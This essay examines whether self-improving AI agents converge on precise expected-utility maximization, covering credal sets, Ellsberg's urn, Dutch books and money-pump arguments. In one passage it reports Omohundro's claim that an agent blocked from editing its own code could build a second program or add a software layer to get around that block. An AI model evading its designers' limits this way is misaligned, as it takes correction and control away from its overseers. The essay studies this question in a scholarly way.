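# Whether self-improving AI agents converge on precise expected-utility maximization

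## What is a precise expected-utility maximizer, and what is the alternative?

In decision theory, an expected-utility maximizer is an agent that chooses, or that an observer can describe as choosing, the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Maximizing expected utility is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that an AI able to rewrite its own program would turn itself into such an agent. The hard cases for his claim are agents deliberately designed not to maximize expected utility. The best-studied of these use a set of probabilities where the standard theory uses one.

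### Expected utility and its axioms

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by the agent's credence in the state of the world that would bring it:

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here *a* is the option, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, *P(s)* is the credence in each state, and *u(a,s)* is the utility of taking *a* when *s* holds. Suppose a walker assigns utility 10 to a dry stroll without an umbrella, 0 to a soaking, and 8 to a stroll with an umbrella in any weather. If the walker's credence in rain is 0.3, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so the walker takes it. The two options have equal expected utility when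 the credence in rain is 0.2.

The utilities come from choices between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The endpoints are arbitrary (with 1 and 5, Bangkok gets 4), but the traveller's preferences fix the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities.

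That example assumes that the traveller values lotteries by their expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in their 1944 book on game theory, removed the assumption. They started from bare preferences and worked out what those preferences must be like for such numbers to exist. Four axioms suffice:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
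- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, it still does when the same chance of some third thing dilutes both.

Their representation theorem proves that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. In these lotteries the odds are given, which is rarely true of real decisions. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage stated axioms for preferences over acts whose results depend on unknown states of the world. If an agent's preferences satisfy them, we can derive both a utility function and a single probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. In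 this debate, "precise" (or "sharp") means that the agent's beliefs assign a single probability to every event.

Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences over every conceivable assignment of outcomes to states, including absurd ones such as an act that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. It also requires completeness, which means the agent can rank any two options, even two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many decision theorists think rationality doesn't demand this, although most of them, following Richard Jeffrey, do ask that the agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without breaking the other requirements of rationality.

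An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to pick something. A gap in its ranking differs from indifference in how the agent behaves when one of two options is improved very slightly. An agent that was indifferent between them will now choose the improved one every time, while an agent that could not compare them may still have no preference.

### Sets of probabilities and three rules for using them

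Each way of filling the gaps in an incomplete ranking gives a probability function, and the set of these functions is called a credal set. It is the usual model of an agent with imprecise credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything. The agent believes whatever the members agree on. Each member updates separately on new evidence, using the ordinary rule of conditional probability.

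The instruction to maximize expected utility no longer picks out an act when different acts maximize it for different members. If the walker's credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.4, for example, leaving the umbrella maximizes expected utility for members below 0.2, while taking it does so for members above 0.2. Theorists have proposed several replacements, three of which matter here.

Gamma-maximin picks the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. The walker takes the umbrella, because it is worth 8 under every member of the set and going without could be worth as little as 6. E-admissibility permits an option if it maximizes expected utility under at least one member. Maximality permits an option unless another has higher expected utility under every member. Both rules let the walker take the umbrella or leave it, and they always agree when there are only two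 options.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) includes a coin example in which each of the three rules gives a different answer. The agent knows only that the probability of heads is between 28% and 70%, and it has six options, with payoffs in units of utility.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility | Permitted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
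| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | E-admissibility, maximality |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Gamma-maximin, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | none |

Option 5 is the safest, so Gamma-maximin selects it. E-admissibility excludes it because it is not the best option at any probability of heads: option 2 is best below 2/5, option 3 between 2/5 and 2/3, and option 1 above that. Maximality allows it because no single alternative beats it across the whole range of probabilities. Troffaes counts this against maximality, since an agent that picks option 2 with a 20% chance and option 3 with an 80% chance gets an expected 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the 2.35 from option 5. If the agent may randomize in this way, maximality and E-admissibility coincide again.

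With only one function in the credal set, all three rules reduce to ordinary expected-utility maximization. With more than one, they depart from it in different ways. Gamma-maximin assigns a single number to every option, so its ranking is complete, but it violates independence. Maximality satisfies independence but allows incomplete preferences. An argument that incomplete preferences are dangerous therefore does not apply to a Gamma-maximin agent.

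### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known case for taking such agents seriously uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The agent bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random and wins 100 dollars if it is right. For simplicity, each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The agent's credal set contains every probability function that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow.

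| Bet | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 66.7 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A Gamma-maximin agent chooses red over black because the minimum expected utility is 33.3 for red and 0 for black. It chooses black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow because the minimums are 66.7 and 33.3. Both times it chooses the bet with known odds, a pattern economists call ambiguity aversion.

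No single probability function produces both strict preferences. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black requires *r* > *b*, but preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and so *b* > *r*. The second pair of bets adds a win on yellow to both bets in the first pair. Under independence (or Savage's version of it, the sure-thing principle), adding the same win to both bets cannot reverse a preference. A precise agent that treats black and yellow alike gives each colour 1/3 and is indifferent in both choices. E-admissibility and maximality permit the ambiguity-averse pattern without requiring it.

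Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately and don't want to correct themselves. The people he described are less pessimistic than Gamma-maximin requires. They act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, but they don't actually expect the worst. It is still unclear how common this pattern is. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 154 people each made 50 investment choices. It found that choices were as consistent with expected utility when probabilities were unknown as when they were known, though rival models had more room to improve the fit when probabilities were unknown.

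### Is the evidence ever too thin for a number?

The main reason for holding a credal set is that evidence often seems too limited to justify a single probability. For example, one coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and another comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. A precise agent may well assign heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins. An agent with imprecise credences can assign 0.5 for the first and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the second, which reflects how little it knows about the second coin.

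Defenders of precision answer that their agent records this too, since another toss would barely change its credence about the familiar coin but would change its credence about the mystery coin considerably. That is right, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it cannot justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, because the two bets still have the same expected utility. The dispute is therefore about whether that preference is reasonable.

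A more homely version of the argument seems to me weaker.

In *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, Clifton imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847, which sounds silly. But 0.5 is also a single number, and as one reader replied, hardly any real decision depends on the difference between the two.

The main argument against credal sets concerns action. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) used a series of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have sharp probabilities. His argument is related to the money pump, a sequence of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it certainly worse off.

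Another objection, which doesn't involve bets, is that evidence too thin to support 0.5 over 0.51 also seems too thin to support the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 over the interval from 0.2 to 0.80001. Carr (2019) makes this objection in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* and recommends a precise credence combined with uncertainty about which credence the evidence supports. The essay *Should you go with your best guess?* concedes that the end points are arbitrary but replies that an interval is still less arbitrary than a point. Carr's objection seriously weakens the view that thin evidence *requires* a particular credal set. But it gives an agent that already has such a set little reason to replace it with a single number, which would also be arbitrary.

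### What convergence could mean

An agent that converges on expected-utility maximization could store one probability function and one utility function and use them to calculate the expected utility of its options before it acts, or it could merely behave as if it did. Representation theorems establish only the second, behavioural claim, and the probability function that rationalizes an agent's choices need not match the agent's beliefs.

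An agent can have imprecise beliefs and still behave like a precise maximizer. For example, a program might hold a credal set and, whenever several options are E-admissible, choose among them using the same member of the set. Each of its choices then maximizes expected utility under that member. Its code still contains the credal set, though, and a different tie-breaking rule would make the set's effect visible in its choices.

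An agent can also fit expected utility approximately. Economists measure the fit by calculating how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets to make the inconsistencies in that person's choices disappear. A score of 0.95 means that the person wasted up to 5% of the budget. None of the 154 people in the data that Dembo and colleagues analysed fitted expected utility perfectly, and 28.6% scored above 0.9. A good approximate fit is weak evidence of precision, though, because an agent with imprecise credences will act much like a precise one wherever its evidence is plentiful. The two agents act differently in situations like the urn.

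An agent can also avoid sure loss without having precise probabilities. Troffaes explains that the highest prices an agent would pay for various bets offered together expose it to a sure loss exactly when no probability function is compatible with those prices. The agent is protected whether one function is compatible or many are. Pressure to avoid sure losses of this kind could therefore leave a credal set unchanged.

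An agent might reach any of these end states by rewriting its own code, because its current way of deciding recommends the change. It might instead leave its own code alone and design a new agent that decides differently. In both cases, the resulting program is its successor. Markets or developers might also eliminate agents that decide in a certain way. This selection doesn't depend on what the agents want, and it can make the population more precise even if no individual agent changes.

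AI alignment researchers use two terms for the routes that depend on the agent's own choice. A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would approve of building a successor that decides the same way, and reflectively stable if the agent would approve *only* of such successors. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold. A satisficer will approve of building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of building a maximizer if it expects the results to clear the threshold, so it is not reflectively stable. An agent that wants only paperclips is stable in that goal, since it will only build other agents that want paperclips.

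Omohundro's prediction requires an imprecise agent to choose a precise successor over a copy of itself. A failure of stability would not be enough to show this, because an agent that permits itself a precise successor may also permit itself a copy.

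## Why might self-improvement lead to expected-utility maximization?

Omohundro made his prediction because he thought any way of deciding other than maximizing expected utility wastes something. He made it in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), explained his reasoning to a general audience in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), and gave a shorter version in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a ten-minute summary of his 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives*.

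### Looking for every flaw

A representation theorem alone doesn't show that machines will maximize expected utility, because it applies only to agents that satisfy its axioms, and a neural network or an evolved program may not. Omohundro therefore asked what an agent would lose by violating the axioms. He defined a vulnerability as something that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. He focused on space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

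The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Someone who would rather be in San Francisco than Palo Alto, in Berkeley than San Francisco, and in Palo Alto than Berkeley will use up fuel driving around the loop and end up where they started. Omohundro also described a bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month.

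Had the bird's ancestors lived among shiny bumpers, those that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring. But natural selection corrects only the mistakes that animals actually get the chance to make. Markets have a similar limit, as Omohundro pointed out. A competitor who spots a flaw can make money from it, which gives the victim a reason to change, but flaws that nobody is exploiting survive. A program that inspects its own code could go further and look for flaws that no rival has found yet. His argument then runs as follows:

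1. An agent that does not behave as an expected-utility maximizer has at least one vulnerability.
2. A self-improving agent looks for all of its possible vulnerabilities.
3. It has an incentive to remove each of them, if the repair is not too expensive.
4. In the limit it has none left. It then behaves as if it had one utility function and one subjective probability distribution, which it updates by Bayes' rule (the ordinary rule of conditional probability).

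This argument is about what the agent itself would want, and Omohundro doubted that designers could stop it from modifying itself. An agent with a built-in revulsion against editing its own code might build a second program to do the forbidden computations, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that.

The conclusion in step 4 is only about the agent's behaviour. Omohundro argued separately that the agent would also write down its utility function. An agent that expects its later versions to modify themselves needs to make clear which goals they should keep. Otherwise, a careless edit or a malicious suggestion could turn an agent that loves books into one that burns them. The talks contain no similar argument for writing down a single probability function.

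The proviso about expense in step 3 means that the agent has to weigh the resources each repair would use against the losses it would prevent, and a flaw that nobody will ever exploit does almost no harm if left alone. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, said explicitly that resources limit rationality: a powerful system should closely approximate the best behaviour available at its level of resources, and should become more rational as its resources grow.

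### Where the single probability comes from

Omohundro distinguished between choices with certain outcomes (the drive around the bay), choices with known odds (roulette), and choices with unknown odds (a horse race). He thought the uncertain cases mattered much more. Yet his only example of a vulnerability in them is a bookmaker offering bets that the agent willingly accepts but is certain to lose money on. He relies on the theorem for the single probability distribution and doesn't argue for it separately.

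An agent can avoid a sure loss to a bookmaker without having precise probabilities, so the threat of such a loss isn't a reason to adopt them. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if a certain horse wins. One agent will buy the ticket for 40 cents and sell it for 20, so a bookmaker can sell it the ticket, buy it back and keep 20 cents whichever horse wins. Another agent has a credal set, a set of probability functions, in which the horse's chance of winning ranges from 0.2 to 0.4. It trades only when it would expect a profit under every function in the set. It will therefore buy the ticket only for less than 20 cents and sell it only for more than 40, so no bookmaker can make a certain profit by selling it the ticket and buying it back.

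Making the first agent's buying price no higher than its selling price is enough to repair the agent, even if the two prices still differ. Troffaes's result about sure loss has the same implication. To get to exactly one probability function, Omohundro's argument needs a vulnerability that comes from incomplete preferences. The usual candidate is a money pump, but philosophers dispute whether it works. A Gamma-maximin agent has complete preferences, so the argument against it needs a vulnerability that comes from violating independence.

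Omohundro remarked that a system is often irrational as a whole because its parts, though each rational, conflict. A credal set looks like an example if we think of it as a committee whose members each have a precise probability function. But a committee wastes resources when it follows one member today and a different member tomorrow. One that acts only on unanimous advice may instead miss opportunities.

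### What a less capable observer would see

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a version of the argument that concerns how agents appear. His Arbital article *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* builds on the idea of a dominated strategy, one for which some alternative does strictly better. In its main example, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. If he pays a million dollars for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a 100,000-dollar dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives by buying the machine instead. If no reallocation of the budget would save more lives, his choices fit some consistent price per life (leaving aside options too large for the budget).

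The administrator does not need to have a price in mind. He might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and reject every option that costs more than $600,000, with no options in between. An observer could then describe his choices equally well with a price of $510,000 or $590,000.

Yudkowsky argues that "sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent." He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but argues that people would not be able to see the remaining flaws in a much more capable machine. If the machine never visibly defeats its own purposes, it must look coherent to them.

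This claim is weaker than Omohundro's and easier to believe, because it doesn't require the machine to examine itself or to be free of flaws. But it still doesn't show that the machine will be a precise maximizer. An agent that bets on red and then on black-or-yellow at Ellsberg's urn makes choices that no single probability function can explain, which anyone can check with a few lines of algebra. Yet these choices don't defeat the agent's own purposes. If both bets depend on the same draw, it collects exactly 100 dollars whatever the colour, as would an agent that made the opposite choices. So people could see that a very capable machine was not a precise maximizer without ever seeing it waste anything.

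### How strong is the incentive?

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that agents have an incentive to become more coherent, though they may not respond to it. The incentive could work in three ways. The agent might reform its own preferences, its makers might design or select for coherence, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. Omohundro's argument concerns only the first of these.

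Grace's later summary, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists what that route requires. The agent has to be able to detect the problem, which is hard if the flaw lies in a relation among all its preferences. The realistic chance of loss has to be large enough to make the repair a priority. The prospect of loss has to motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent has to be able to change its preferences. Grace concludes that there is generally some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter. After hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, for example, people still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery problems in which many people violate independence.

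The requirement about motivation is the least obvious of these. An agent might pay a penny to trade around a circle of pizza toppings and end up with the slice it began with. An observer would see a wasted penny, but the agent preferred each new slice to the last, and it could conclude that losing a penny is as good as a series of improvements. Grace therefore doubts that an incoherent agent's own preferences must make it want to become coherent. Incoherence can also spread to other preferences. If an agent is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars, its preferences imply that it is indifferent between one dollar and two. An agent that reasons this way about everything can justify becoming less coherent just as well as becoming more coherent.

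One answer is that the agent may also have preferences about whole courses of action. If it would rather keep a penny than lose it for nothing, and it notices that its policy loses pennies this way, it has a reason to change the policy. This answer works well for an agent with a credal set, because a sure loss is bad under every probability function in the set. The agent therefore has a clear motive to remove sure losses. But which single function should replace the set depends on which member is used to evaluate the options, so this motive doesn't favor any particular way of becoming precise.

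In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept as nearly certain that an AI could develop in the way Omohundro describes, but they question whether it very probably would. They argue that an agent might regard becoming a maximizer as dangerous. A maximizer will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in expected utility, so an agent that writes the function badly could permanently lose things it cares about. They also point out that people are exploitable in theory but rarely lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An expected-utility maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that isn't one yet has no reason to agree. This seems right, and it matters for any argument about self-modification because the agent decides whether to change by its current standards.

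Armstrong et al. also give humans as a counterexample, since few people try to become more rational and some avoid it. This evidence is weaker because, as one reader objected, humans have constraints that hardly any AI would share.

### Is it worth being impossible to exploit?

The philosopher Adam Bales has given the argument its most careful test. He restates it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do cognitive work roughly as well as people can, and he identifies three premises:

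- Exploitability: an agent that violates any of the four axioms is open to a money pump.
- Avoidance: AGI will not be exploitable in this way.
- Informativeness: knowing that AGI behaves as if it maximizes expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. He objects to the exploitability argument because nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and refuses to give up B for any gamble on A that carries a risk of C, however small. If it still prefers A minus a penny to B, it will pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10% or one in a billion. That may be odd, but the penny does remove a risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed to lose. A system that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might choose this way on purpose.

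This objection need not defeat the argument. Bales suggests keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption or using a formal model that doesn't require it. His objection also doesn't support having imprecise credences, because an agent can violate continuity while assigning a precise probability to every event, and a Gamma-maximin agent can satisfy continuity with imprecise probabilities.

His case against avoidance bears more directly on self-improvement. He begins with institutions that survive fierce competition even though they are exploitable. For example, a company board of three might decide by majority vote when Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director's preferences can be consistent even though the board's are circular. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the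 benefits outweigh it.

He then argues that immunity to exploitation is less valuable than it appears. To exploit a flaw, someone must know about it, want to take advantage of it and have the means. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. A rival can also take advantage of an AI through threats, false information or a better understanding of the stock market, and these methods work just as well against a perfect expected-utility maximizer.

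Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort of repairing an AI's preferences could instead go into teaching it finance, which might protect it better. Exact maximization takes a lot of computation. And if an AI builds a successor with repaired preferences, the successor may pay for things that the AI itself doesn't want. Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits.

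Omohundro notes that even a small saving can justify a repair, because an agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and then benefits for the rest of its existence. Bales himself mentions that rivals might find an AI easier to exploit than a person if they could read its code. How much these points weaken Bales's argument must depend on the agent's surroundings. His argument succeeds against the prediction that advanced AI will have no exploitable flaws, but it gives little reason to expect large and obvious ones to last.

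Bales still accepts a weaker claim, that development will push AGI towards approximating an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Omohundro similarly said that evolution and markets correct the flaws that cause trouble in practice. The pressure Bales describes is only towards avoiding exploitation, so if an agent with a credal set already cannot be exploited, that pressure gives it no reason to change.

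### Does any behaviour count as maximizing expected utility?

Bales rejects informativeness because an observer can fit a utility function to any behavior. An agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time, seems to have circular preferences. But perhaps it wants a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, and thinks each is worth a penny. In general, we can assign utility 1 to whatever an agent does and 0 to everything else. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this point to argue that coherence theorems do not show that advanced AI will pursue goals in any ordinary sense. In Grace's example, even a creature that lies on the ground twitching maximizes expected utility if its utility function assigns high utility to exactly those twitches.

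The same trick removes the difference between precise and imprecise agents. Suppose an agent at Ellsberg's urn has a credence of 1/3 in each colour and gets one extra unit of utility from holding a bet with known odds. A bet on red is then worth 34.3 and one on black 33.3, while black-or-yellow is worth 67.7 and red-or-yellow 66.7. The ambiguity-averse choices now maximize expected utility under a single probability function. If utilities like this are allowed, the prediction that agents will converge on expected-utility maximization holds however agents behave, so it is uninformative.

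The usual reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. If utility depends only on the dollars won and increases with them, no single probability function fits the choices at the urn, so the prediction can be wrong again. Yudkowsky's hospital example includes such a restriction, since the administrator cares only about lives. Omohundro's account of vulnerabilities includes one too, since he assumes that the agent would rather keep its time and energy than lose them for nothing.

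Bales accepts that restrictions can restore the content, but says they must be true of the systems in question. We might look for such restrictions in current training methods, or argue that successful agents tend to have fairly simple goals. Either way, the prediction depends on substantial knowledge about future AI, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

Grace argues that an agent's internal workings restrict which preferences we can attribute to it. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to 7 dollars to add morning classes, and then switches to evening-only access to save a dollar. The user now pays 6 dollars for less than the original membership offered. If the program actually contains preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next, it is incoherent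 by its own standards and has a reason to change, even though an outsider could invent a utility function that values this exact sequence.

This is the better reply for agents deliberately built with a credal set. Their designers know what the utility function covers and that the program stores many probability functions, so they don't need to infer either from behaviour. The reply also shows how little redescription can accomplish, since an observer can attribute the agent's bets to a taste for known odds without changing its code.

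### The argument in 2026

The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) restates the case in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey that invites other mathematicians into the field. He starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and argues that real agents with circular preferences will pay for trades that return them to where they started. Competition may therefore select over time for agents that we can model as maximizing something, even if nobody designed them to. He adds a reason that Omohundro did not give, which is that developers now train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning. This method scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds an explicit objective into the training. Levine warns, however, that the trained agent often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, particularly in conditions unlike those of its training. He also considers the theory's assumption of unlimited computing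 power a serious drawback.

This version of the argument relies only on selection by competitors and developers, the kind of pressure that Omohundro considered too narrow to remove every flaw. It drops self-inspection, which Bales had already set aside because he was unsure that AI systems would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

Levine and Bales also assume precise probabilities from the start. The lotteries in Levine's theorem have known odds, and his agent has a single probability distribution over the states of the world. Bales defines an agent's options by the credences it assigns to their outcomes. Competition and training might still favour precise agents, but only if agents with credal sets do worse in practice, and a theorem about lotteries with known odds cannot establish that.

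## Can an agent with imprecise credences be exploited?

The classic argument for giving every event a single probability comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who in the 1930s treated an agent's credences as the prices at which it would buy or sell bets. Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow and another pays a dollar if it doesn't. An agent that will pay 60 cents for each ticket spends 120 cents on a pair that always returns 100. A set of bets that together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. An agent that prices each ticket at 40 cents also loses money, because a bookmaker can buy both tickets from it for 80 cents and collect a dollar. To avoid a guaranteed loss, the agent's two prices must add up to exactly one dollar, and similar combinations of bets show that its other prices must obey the laws of probability.

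The agent with the 40-cent prices loses only because de Finetti required it to name one price and let the bookmaker choose whether it bought or sold at that price. The statistician Peter Walley dropped this requirement in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities and let the agent sell at a higher price than it buys, as with the horse-race ticket. If its credence in rain runs from 0.2 to 0.4, it will buy the rain ticket for up to 20 cents and sell it for at least 40. It will buy the no-rain ticket for up to 60 cents and sell it for at least 80. Together the two tickets always pay a dollar, so a bookmaker loses at least 20 cents by selling the agent both for at most 80 cents or buying both from it for at least $1.20.

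The same protection extends to any finite collection of bets. The agent accepts a bet only if its expected value is non-negative under every probability function in the credal set. Expected values add, so the accepted bets together also have a non-negative expected value under every function. But a Dutch book loses money in every state of the world, so its expected value is negative under every function. The agent therefore cannot have accepted all the bets in a Dutch book.

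The proof depends on the agent refusing any bet that has a negative expected value under even one member of its credal set. The more permissive rules, E-admissibility and maximality, allow the agent to buy the rain ticket for 39 cents, since its expected value is 40 cents under one member, and then sell it for 21, since its expected value is 20 cents under another. The agent then loses 18 cents whether or not it rains. An agent that follows the stricter rule avoids this loss but can miss guaranteed gains.

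### Elga's two bets

Elga's 2010 argument uses such a missed gain. Bet A loses 10 if some proposition H is true and wins 15 otherwise. Bet B wins 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. The agent knows about both bets in advance, is offered A and then immediately B, and learns nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 5.

Suppose the agent's credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of A then ranges from 12.5 down to −5, and that of B from −7.5 up to 10. An agent that considers each bet separately may refuse both, and it will if it accepts only bets with positive expected value at every credence in the range. An agent with a precise credence always takes at least one, because A has positive expected value at any credence below 0.6 and B at any credence above 0.4.

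An agent that refuses both bets forgoes a sure gain of 5 but loses nothing. A rival can't exploit the refusal, since anyone who offers both bets is giving away 5. Agents that accept such offers may still grow richer than agents that refuse them, which matters for selection by markets. The agent also has its own reason to want the 5, because gaining 5 has higher expected utility than gaining nothing under every credence function in its credal set.

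An agent can collect the sure gain of 5 without a precise credence. A Gamma-maximin agent only has to look one step ahead. If it takes A, it will also accept B, because adding B turns a possible loss into a sure gain. If it refuses A, it will refuse B as well and end up with nothing. It therefore takes A and then B.

Foresight alone does not stop an agent that uses E-admissibility or maximality from refusing both bets, because once it has refused A, it may either take or refuse B. Defenders of imprecise credences reply that the agent could compare whole plans at the start and rule out refusing both bets, since accepting both is better under every probability function in its set. Or it could let its past choices restrict its later ones, so that it must take B after refusing A.

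Elga objected that these replies make the decision about B depend on something the agent doesn't care about. If the agent cares only about money, its prospects after refusing A are the same as those of an agent that never heard of A, yet only the agent that refused A has to take B. This is a serious objection to a theory about which reasons an agent has at the moment of choice, but less serious for an agent deciding how to run itself. Taking B was already permissible, so an agent that takes B because it remembers refusing A never acts against its credences.

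### A money pump for incomplete preferences

Credal sets and incomplete preferences are closely related. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms, strengthens an axiom about how utilities may vary between states, and shows that a set of probabilities and utilities then represents the agent's preferences. A money pump against incomplete preferences would therefore threaten any agent that uses its credal set with a permissive rule.

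In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) calls a gap in an agent's ranking a preferential gap. Making one option slightly better or worse often doesn't close the gap. The agent with a credence in rain of 0.2 to 0.4 prefers 30 cents to 29, but has a preferential gap between the rain ticket and either amount. Suppose it starts with 30 cents and can swap them for the ticket, and then swap the ticket for 29 cents. Neither swap is against its preferences, but if it makes both, it has paid a cent for nothing.

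This is a weak money pump because nothing forces the agent to make the second swap, so the exploiter may only have sold a ticket for 30 cents. Gustafsson therefore designed a longer sequence that is supposed to force the agent to pay. The agent again starts with 30 cents and knows every offer in advance. Accepting an offer ends the sequence.

| Step | Offer | If the agent declines | What Gustafsson's reasoning recommends |
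|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 cents | It goes to step 2 | Accept |
| 2 | 28 cents | It goes to step 3 | Either |
| 3 | The ticket | It goes to step 4 | Accept |
| 4 | The ticket less one cent | It keeps its 30 cents | Either |

The agent reasons backwards from the last step. At step 4 it has a gap between its options, so it might choose either. If it declines the ticket at step 3, it could therefore end up with the ticket less one cent, which is worse than the ticket, and it cannot end up with anything it prefers to the ticket. So it would accept at step 3. Step 2 is then a choice between 28 cents and the ticket, and again it might choose either. If it declines 29 cents at step 1, it could end up with 28 cents, and it cannot end up with anything it prefers to 29. So it accepts the 29 cents, though it could have kept 30 by declining every offer.

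The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is a principle of precaution, which says that the agent should avoid a path that might end worse and cannot end better. The second, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Without separability, the agent at step 4 could refuse the ticket less one cent because it had just turned down the ticket itself. Gustafsson regards this as a sunk-cost fallacy, since the better ticket is no longer available.

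He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they lead to trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely. That may be right for a theory of rationality, but whether AI systems will change their preferences depends on the situations they expect to meet. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales doubts that full immunity to exploitation is worth what an agent would have to give up for it.

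### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a policy that blocks these money pumps. Under it, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If it has swapped 30 cents for the ticket, it will refuse to swap the ticket for 29 cents. In the longer sequence, it can safely decline 29 cents at step 1, because it will not accept 28 cents at step 2. If it later declines the ticket, it will not accept the ticket less one cent either. It ends up with the ticket or with its original 30 cents.

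The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own choices. The policy only guides the agent's choice when there is a gap in its preferences. Gustafsson would object that the policy violates separability, but a program can keep a list of the offers it has declined without giving up anything it cares about. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz argued that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, one that makes a plan and sticks to it. He denied that rationality requires resoluteness, but an agent can use it to protect itself whether or not rationality requires it.

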